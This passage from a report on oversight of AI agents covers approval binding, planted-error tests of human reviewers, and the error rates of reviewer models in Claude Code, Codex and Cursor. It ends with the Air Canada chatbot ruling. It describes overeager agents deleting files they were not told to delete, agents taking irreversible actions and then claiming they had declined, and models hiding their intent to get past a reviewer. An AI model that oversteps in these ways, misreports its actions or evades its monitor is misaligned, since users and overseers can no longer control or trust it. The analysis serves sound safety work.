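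The monitor flagged 107 of 120 requests that broke a restriction, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It wrongly flagged five of 120 legitimate requests. The monitor can also block actions without involving a person. In simulated attacks on one small model, automatic blocking reduced the runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 to six out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. But automatic blocking needs a full record. When some of the record was missing, blocking every "unknown" cut the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a person and stating which evidence is missing.

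AWS recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning along with the proposed action, its data sources and its possible consequences. The reasoning can reveal a misunderstanding, but if planted instructions have misled the agent, its explanation may be misleading too. A harness should therefore take the recipient, amount and file history from its own records, and label the explanation as the agent's.

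### Tying an approval to the action that runs

A well-informed approval gives no protection if the harness runs a different call from the one approved. A call can change between approval and execution, for example while it waits in a queue overnight. The agent may revise it after an error, or a colleague may edit the file the call will send. If the harness has recorded only that someone approved "a refund", that approval could cover a different order or a larger amount that nobody has reviewed.

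To prevent a call from changing between approval and execution, the harness can store the exact call that the person saw, including its arguments and the contents of any file that affects the result. It then computes a hash of this material, a short string that changes if any part of the material changes. If the person can edit the call, the harness must compute this hash after the last edit. Just before execution, it computes the hash again. If the two differ, the approval no longer applies and the person has to review the new version. Each approval should also work only once and expire after a set time.

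European payment law requires a similar link, called dynamic linking. Under a European Commission regulation, a provider authenticating a customer for a remote payment must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee. Changing either one invalidates the resulting authentication code. The provider accepts each code only once and must protect the displayed information from tampering.

For a batch of payments, the code covers the total amount and the named payees. The shop could make approval of a plan more exact in the same way. A manager might approve a list of 40 refunds totalling $3,200, and the harness would need new approval before changing an amount or adding a customer.

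### Signed mandates for agent purchases

An amount and a payee don't identify what the customer is buying. This matters more when an agent has filled the basket. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard that Google announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. It ties the customer's approval to the order itself, using signed documents called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how this works when the customer is present:

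1. The merchant signs the final order, called the checkout, and sends it to the shopping agent.
2. The agent prepares a checkout mandate, which authorises the purchase, and a payment mandate, which authorises the payment. Both are tied to a hash of the merchant's signed checkout.
3. A separate screen shows the customer the contents of the mandates, and the customer signs them. The software behind this screen must not use a language model.
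4. The company that holds the customer's payment details verifies the payment mandate before it releases a payment credential.
5. The merchant verifies the checkout mandate and compares the hash with that of its own checkout before completing the order.

If the hashes differ, the merchant must return an error. AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so it keeps the model away from the screen where the customer gives consent. The mandates and signed receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute. They show what the customer authorised, but can't show that the customer read it carefully. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers approved 43.3% of unsafe requests even though they were shown the exact arguments.

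AP2 also allows purchases while the customer is away. The customer signs "open" mandates in advance. These can set a budget and list the permitted payment methods, as AP2's overview explains. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for one order. The merchant and the payment companies check that order against the customer's limits, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agent. The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

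These mandates act as an "allow" rule with enforceable limits. They limit the agent only by what the customer wrote down, which may leave out some of what the customer wanted. If the customer sets a $300 limit for a flight and doesn't mention stops, a $290 flight with two stops will pass every check.

An open mandate also fits poorly with payment rules that require the customer to know the amount and the payee. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*, which discusses the UK's similar rules, asks whether authentication under such a mandate concerns the customer's identity or the authority delegated to the agent. It suggests possible ways to comply, including authenticating the customer when they first authorise the agent and using an existing exemption for merchants on the customer's trusted list. Whether these are enough will depend on how each system obtains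 consent.

In the United States, companies have a legal reason to keep a confirmation step. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a model law adopted by 49 states may let people cancel an agent's mistaken purchase if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.

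## Testing whether people catch bad actions

Even a well-designed confirmation step won't stop a bad action if the reviewer approves it. A deployer can measure *r*, the share of bad actions that a reviewer stops, by planting known bad actions among the real requests and counting how many the reviewer refuses.

### Planting known bad actions

The shop could test its refund reviewers by having the harness add two false requests, such as a refund for an order already refunded, to the 100 or so they review each day. Reviewers don't know which requests are false. If someone approves one, the harness discards it, so no money moves. It also records the type of error and how many requests that person had already reviewed that day.

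At two false requests a day, staff see 60 in 30 days. If they stop 36, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 72%. Reliably detecting a fall from 60% to 40% would take more than three months, because the shop would need nearly 100 false requests before the fall and as many after it.

The approval rate is easier to collect but shows little about whether reviewers catch bad actions, because most requests are harmless. Suppose ten of 1,000 refund requests are wrong. A perfect reviewer approves 99% of the requests, and one who clicks "approve" every time approves 100%. A third reviewer, who refuses 30 requests at random, has the lowest approval rate of the three, at 97%, but will probably stop none of the ten wrong refunds.

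*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws in the work of their internal agents and report how many get past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. The paper notes that US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the tester knows but the laboratory doesn't. Pistillo and colleagues' employer, Apollo Research, has tested monitoring software at Anthropic and OpenAI with planted flaws, but they know of no published test of the human reviewers. At Anthropic, people read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that the monitors flag each week.

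Such tests probably overstate how many real errors people catch, because reviewers who suspect a test check more carefully. The results also apply only to the kinds of error the tester planted.

### One dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this kind with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor hired them for a coding study in a specially built test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

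The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. In auto mode, a reviewer model checks actions in place of the user, and it blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts stopped it about 5% of the time. The model's block rate did not change with session length.

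If the engineer in the earlier live-server example performed like these testers, asking for their confirmation would be worthwhile at the start of a session but not after 50 prompts.

The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that got past the model. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the model alone. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, so the commands that the model missed seem to have been harder than average for people too.

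Developers at work might do better than these testers, who were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. Even if developers stopped four times as many of the commands as the testers did, they would stop 54%, still far below 89%.

Each person got only one planted command, so the study gives a good estimate of the group's average but can't show how any one person's attention changes. The 17% and the 5% come from different people. If those who reached 50 prompts were clicking through quickly from the start, part of the drop reflects who they were rather than fatigue. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or how the study chose when to show the dangerous command.

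Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it published the results in its announcement that auto mode would become the default on several subscription plans. Anthropic doesn't say there who chose the commands, and the model would score higher if they resembled those it had learned to block. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the model blocked in the experiment, and a model that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The study is therefore better evidence that the testers caught few harmful commands than that the model is a good reviewer.

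Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice is compatible with the experiment, because someone reviewing one important change may read it more carefully than someone answering their fiftieth prompt.

### Catch rates in other experiments

University researchers who don't sell such a product have also measured low catch rates. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues had 303 participants do realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé led the agent to favour that candidate. Only 8.6% of participants noticed that something was wrong.

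In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to each do six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 errors, and in 34 of the other 43 cases they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Asking reviewers how sure they are is therefore no substitute for planting errors to see whether they catch them. The share who fixed the error ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a test with only one kind of error could give a very misleading result.

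In two other tasks, the code visibly failed its checks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when they had done one correct task in between. The last result comes from only six people, but it suggests that a visible failure makes people careful only briefly.

Catch rates were higher in experiments where bad items were more common:

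| Experiment | How common bad items were | Share caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden errors in a third of tasks, visible ones in another third | 39% of hidden errors |
| Yan, approval of each action | Seven of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Half of requests | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |

The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that the frequency of errors caused their different results. Still, a deployer should plant errors sparingly, because a queue in which half the requests are false does not resemble normal work.

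### Prompts and plans in real use

Anthropic also reports that people using Claude Code on their own projects approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Users could approve 97% of prompts even if they reviewed each one carefully, because most of the commands may be safe. The plan rejections show that users do push back on some requests. But people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they miss.

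Many commands run without the user being asked. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to let almost anything run, usually by allowing every Python or Node command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions and users caught 13.6% of those they were asked about, these bypasses would reduce the overall catch rate to about 10%. Zhong and colleagues found that some users accept this risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

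### What practitioners say about reading requests

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of their habits. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

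About 77% of them check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Checking selectively is a sensible way to save effort, provided the prompt shows the danger.

These are self-reports from volunteers recruited partly through professional contacts and social media. The overconfidence Dissanayake and colleagues measured suggests that some respondents who say they read carefully miss more than they think.

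Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since people may approve actions because they are tired or in a hurry. This is a problem for Yan's suggestion that software could propose standing rules based on such approvals. If a user clicks through 20 similar prompts before a deadline and then accepts the proposed rule just as quickly, the software will stop asking about actions the user never really considered.

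Of the practitioners surveyed, 52% review the result once the agent has finished. This was relatively easy for the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 12 of whom worked at the same company, as they delegated fairly small tasks. Reviewing afterwards doesn't help with actions that nobody can undo.

### Months of reviewing agents' code

The drop in Anthropic's study happened within a session. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar change over months. They analysed 11,429 reviews of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, written by AI agents. The reviews came from 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests on GitHub during seven months of 2025. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest:

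| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of inline comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and inline comments fell by 22%. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

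The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. However, this comparison is by calendar month, not by reviewer experience. Too few reviewers had enough data for a person-by-person comparison.

### Habituation or justified trust

Reviewers may have stopped looking closely out of habit, or they may have learned that the agents' code was usually good. *Habituation at the Gate* leans towards habit as the explanation, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. It argues that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more often but inspect just as thoroughly. This argument is weak because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on.

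The timing of approvals is better evidence. Approvals rose as reviewers gained experience, but after controlling for experience, they hardly rose with the calendar date. If approvals had risen only because the agents improved during the year, the date should have mattered more. But developers may also get better at instructing agents as they gain experience, which would improve the code they later review.

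Yu, Liu and Zhang's *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up using the same data, confirmed the rise in approvals but described it as small. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the follow-up found that these were no shorter or less specific than before. Neither study measured how many defects turned up in the approved code, which would be the most direct way to tell whether the trust was justified.

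Planted errors would show whether reviewers were catching less, but not why, because people also read an agent's work less closely when they have good reason to trust it. For a deployer, the important measure is how many errors get through. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% while the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 30%. The errors that get through fall from 4 to 0.7 per 1,000 actions, so the system is safer despite the weaker review, at least until the agent's error rate rises again.

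Anthropic's experiment is easier to interpret on this point because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Anyone who read and understood one had a reason to refuse it, however reliable the agent had been until then, so most of the approvals were probably due to inattention.

### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list many ways to keep reviewers attentive. Theirs is a position paper, without experiments of its own. *Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers, having someone else inspect long runs of approvals and showing reviewers how their approval rate is changing, but did not test any of these. Other studies give some indirect evidence:

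| Remedy | How it would work | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer prompts | Ask only about actions that need judgement, or group related ones | Yan's participants did not block more overreach when they saw ten prompts instead of 18 |
| Breaks, shifts and rotation | Relieve people before their attention fades | No direct test; the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study suggests a benefit |
| Separation of roles | The approver doesn't benefit from the action | No direct test |
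| Watching for fading attention | Flag faster reviews, fewer refusals or fewer questions | In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 where they didn't |
| Feedback on missed errors | Tell reviewers what they got wrong | In the same study, the share of hidden errors fixed rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw their first results |
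| Practice with a compromised agent | Let people experience an attack safely | Over 90% of those who perceived the risk told Li and colleagues that they had become more cautious |

Yan's result doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts. The simulation was probably too short to cause much fatigue, and the participants who saw ten prompts also knew that a model was handling some of the actions.

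The results on feedback and practice are promising but incomplete. Every participant in the programming study received feedback between rounds, so the improvement could have come from practice alone. Li and colleagues asked people whether they felt more cautious, but feeling more cautious doesn't show that they would catch the next attack. Li and colleagues also conclude that a warning should interrupt the user's work and be quick to verify.

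Review time is easy to record, but part of the five-minute difference is the time it takes to fix an error. Gaze and heart-rate measurements did not reliably distinguish the people who fixed the errors from those who missed them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behavior to score well on whatever is measured. A reviewer who knows that software is timing each decision can leave the window open and do something else.

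Rotation and separation of roles need more than one person, so the shop can use them but a developer working alone with a coding agent can't. If the shop judges support staff by tickets closed per hour, they have a reason to approve refunds quickly, so it could give the reviews to someone without that target. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed planted errors to decide when a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. After several months, the shop could use its records of false refund requests to estimate how many reviews its staff can do before they start missing more, and end each reviewing shift before that point.

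## Letting a model decide what needs approval

Several companies now offer a model that reviews an agent's actions, which helps developers who have no colleague to share the reviewing. The user sees only the few actions that the agent and the reviewer can't resolve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains one such system in detail.

### How auto mode handles an action

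Many actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code runs read-only tools, such as file searches, without a check, along with any actions the user has allowed under a narrow standing rule. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the reviewer, because the user can usually inspect and revert them with version control. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one allowing every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the reviewer.

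Everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the reviewer:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no without any reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
2. If the filter flags the action, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

The action runs if the filter clears it or if the slower check does. Otherwise, the harness blocks it, gives the agent the reason, and tells it to look for a safer way to do the task without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user to step in. If the agent is running unattended in a script, the harness ends the run instead.

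The reviewer's instructions include more than 20 default rules about what to block, such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside the company and switching off logging. An organisation can edit these rules and list the services it trusts. By default, the only trusted resource is the code repository the agent is working in.

### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes everything else the agent wrote so the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions.

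Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs for the reviewer. When the reviewer also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it caught less overreach. When it read only the tool calls, it caught more but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the reviewer can't check facts that appear only in the tool results. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up. By August, Anthropic had partly filled this gap by supplying some facts separately. The reviewer now gets information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads code, and a list of files with uncommitted changes before the agent runs a git command that could discard unsaved work. Apollo Research then retested the reviewer on synthetic attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught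 about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

OpenAI chose differently for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI says the reviewer reads the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. This gives the reviewer more facts, but also more text that could mislead it.

### Error rates in March 2026

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer works. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Anthropic measured both for auto mode:

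| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 tool calls made during Anthropic employees' normal work. The second comes from only 52 actions, because each one required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice.

A 17% miss rate means the model let through about nine of the 52 actions. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%, so the true rate could be about half the reported one or nearly double it. The interval also accounts only for chance variation. All 52 actions had been refused by an employee or flagged afterwards, so the test would leave out any kind of overreach that tends to go unnoticed.

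Suppose agents propose a million actions, 100 of them dangerous. At the March rates, 17 dangerous actions would run. The reviewer would block the other 83, along with about 4,000 harmless ones, so only one block in 49 would stop a dangerous action. A person who had to look at every block would soon get used to overruling them. This is a good reason to return blocks to the agent first, since it can then usually recover from a mistaken block with one more attempt.

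The fast filter alone would let only about seven dangerous actions through but would block 85,000 harmless ones. Adding the slower check prevents about 81,000 mistaken blocks and lets ten more dangerous actions run. If each mistaken block costs 10 cents in delay and computing, the slower check saves about $8,100, which is worthwhile only if the ten extra dangerous actions cost less than about $780 each. An agent with access to a production database could easily do more damage than that. But the filter alone would be barely usable, because a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions.

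A deployer can avoid this trade-off for the worst actions by ruling them out. Anthropic later added a category of actions that the reviewer is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants one of these actions done has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

### Vague requests read as consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of shared code. Sometimes the reviewer treated the user's approval of one earlier action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

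Agents misread vague requests too. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), three of four coding agents given the same request to tidy up a project deleted an old settings file they should have kept. The reviewing model has to work out what the user meant from the same few words as the agent, so a vague request can mislead both.

It helps to separate how dangerous an action is from whether the user authorised it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) scores how far an agent went beyond the user's "effective mandate", meaning what a reasonable user would think they had authorised. It separately scores how serious and reversible the unauthorised actions were. Auto mode's misses are typically mistakes about what the user authorised.

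*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts for software operations tasks in which the goal was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those it should have blocked, partly because 93 of the 253 were edits to project files, which the reviewer does not check. Among the 160 actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

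Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases. The result suggests that a deployer whose staff write short, vague requests shouldn't rely on that figure. It also shows that letting project edits through is unsafe when a file in the project controls something outside it. The test is from April, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewer.

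### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a production database would score 7 for severity.

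Harm at least that severe, which the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on what the software flags as well as on what the agents do. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each caused serious harm. If the software flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe.

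Users also choose their mode. Customer interviews published by Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) include one with a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, who goes back to checking each tool call by hand when he works on production systems. Mistakes there are more likely to score 7 or above, so manual approval could look worse simply because people use it for riskier work. The experiment with paid testers avoids this problem because the people and the model judged the same commands.

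### Reviewers at OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI and Cursor each call their reviewer Auto-review. In OpenAI's version, the agent works inside a sandbox and the reviewer checks only actions that would reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 prompts.

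Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The reviewer can open files before it decides, so it can read a script before letting the agent run it.

To test the reviewer, Cursor labelled 6,122 actions from about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions and added invented dangerous cases because real ones were too rare. It also ran the same case several times. Mixed results, such as allowing an action six times and blocking it four times, usually meant the instructions were too vague.

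| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions the reviewer checks | Those not covered by safe tools, user rules or project edits | Those that would leave the sandbox | Those not covered by allowlists or the sandbox |
| How often it blocks | 0.4% of harmless actions | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| Overreach it stops | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases | No figure given |

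The three products can't be ranked by block rate, because each harness sends its reviewer a different selection of actions. Cursor's figures also measure only how rarely the reviewer interrupts users, and a reviewer that approved every action would never interrupt them.

### Execute, ask or refuse

These reviewers mainly allow or block actions, and the user gets involved later if the agent gets stuck. A reviewer could also send actions it is unsure about straight to a person, much as Horvitz's LookOut asked when it was unsure. Before auto mode, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro built a reviewer like this. Vorwerck reports that it approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack.

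Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small model to decide whether to execute an action, ask the user or refuse. The model should ask when an action is acceptable in principle but its purpose or target is unclear, and refuse when the action would be wrong whatever the user intended. For training data, they had an agent work with invented records in real office software, including a password manager and a health records system. Two language models labelled each step. Chen and colleagues settled the disagreements and checked the whole test set themselves.

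The model gives each of the three responses a probability. If refusing is the most likely, it refuses. Otherwise it compares only the other two:

```
q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))
```

The model executes the action if q reaches a threshold set by the deployer, and asks if q is lower. Suppose the probabilities are 0.50 for executing, 0.30 for asking and 0.20 for refusing. Then q is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.30), or 0.625, so the model asks if the threshold is 0.68 and executes if it is 0.50. The deployer can therefore make the model more or less cautious without retraining it, but no threshold turns a refusal into an execution. The threshold that best balanced the two kinds of mistake was 0.78 for the password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

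On 1,436 test steps, the trained model chose the right response 91.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the best general-purpose model tested, Claude Opus 4.7. The trained model asked the user first in 5% of the cases where it should have executed the action, and executed the action in 5% of the cases where it should have asked. It also adapted better to individual preferences. When a note about the user changed the right answer, for example because a cautious user wanted to confirm all permanent changes, Opus's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.5%, while the trained model's fell only from 88.4% to 87.0%.

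This comparison favours the trained model, which had learned from thousands of examples labelled in the same way as the test, while the others received only written instructions. On an email system left out of the training, its lead over Opus shrank to 4.5 percentage points, and it asked about 16.5% of the actions it should have executed. Even with a 5% rate of unnecessary questions, an agent that took 200 harmless actions would interrupt its user about ten times. Normal work probably contains fewer borderline actions than the test, in which asking was the right response a third of the time.

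*DelegationBench* (2026) distinguishes asking for permission from asking for missing information. If the shop's agent can't determine which of two orders a customer means, a button marked "Approve refund" doesn't provide that information.

### Agents that stop when unsure

Some researchers have tried getting the agent itself to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions. In one, the user wants to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

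Each model did the tasks under three sets of instructions: ordinary ones, ones that added that it could quit, and ones that listed situations in which it must quit, such as needing more information to act safely. Another model simulated the tools and graded the results from 0 to 3. Telling the models they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Listing when they must quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

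| Model, given the list | Tasks it quit | Safety score, before and after | Helpfulness score, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

GPT-5 scored nearly as well on safety as Claude 4 Sonnet but quit about a sixth as often, so a model can score well without a high quit rate.

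The small loss of helpfulness is less impressive because most of the models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with, so quitting couldn't lower their scores much. All the tasks were designed to be risky, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon routine work. An agent that quits early also makes few risky tool calls, which are what the safety score measures.

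*AgentAbstain* (2026) includes the missing routine work by pairing tasks an agent should carry out with versions it should decline. It tests 17 models in four harnesses and concludes that knowing when not to act remains unsolved. Some agents took an irreversible action and then told the user they had declined. A harness should therefore use its log of tool calls, not the agent's final message, to determine whether the agent stopped.

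More elaborate rules for stopping have not helped much so far. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) compared 18 rules for deciding when an agent should act or step back with making the best single choice every time. Only three beat this baseline, the best of them by a small margin. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that studies measure either whether agents stop in time or whether they go beyond their task, but never both together. The studies therefore can't show whether agents that stop more often also go beyond their task less.

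### One fallible model checking another

Reviewer models can make mistakes too, and they may make the same ones as the agent, since both may come from the same company and have been trained on similar data. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's reviewer does not guarantee security. A model that hid its intentions could make a request that looked harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

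They still see a benefit in separating the roles. Developers train the main agent to finish tasks, which can lead it to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run, and developers can test and improve that decision separately.

A test of the whole system may not show how much the reviewer contributes. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against the models running in auto mode. But Anthropic reports that only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with permission checks switched off, so most of the protection in that test came from the models.

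Defenders usually answer the objection by comparing the reviewer with the check that people actually perform. The paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the model stopped 89%, and many users avoid prompts altogether. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully.

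This reply is convincing for routine coding if the amount of work stays the same. The testers let through about eight times as many of the dangerous commands as the model did, so a developer who switched to the model and ran eight times as many sessions would be no safer. An increase that large is plausible, since the Nuro engineer usually has three or four sessions open at once, and Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

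The reply also applies only to the choice between two reviewers, and is no reason to give up narrow credentials or separate backups. If the PocketOS token had permitted only domain changes, the deletion would have failed no matter who or what approved it.

A deployer can also require a person's approval for some actions and let the model decide on the rest. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* specifies that a tool covered by an explicit "ask" rule still triggers a prompt in auto mode. At the healthcare company Garner Health, an engineering manager configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he didn't want Claude writing to other people on his behalf without his permission.

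## When statements and scores bind without any tool

The manager at Garner Health had good reason to treat messages separately, because a message can commit a company even if no software acts on it. Permissions and reviewer models may miss such a commitment because they check tool calls, and a chatbot's reply to a customer usually isn't one.

### Air Canada's bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Relying on this, Moffatt bought return flights from Vancouver to Toronto for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that excluded claims made after travel.

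Moffatt brought the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. This required that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, the statement was wrong or misleading, the airline was careless in making it, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss.

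Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The link to the correct policy didn't help the airline's case, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another.

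Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff but didn't submit them, so the case doesn't settle whether clear terms could have protected the airline. It also doesn't show how courts will assess language models, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked.

### The Hamm ruling

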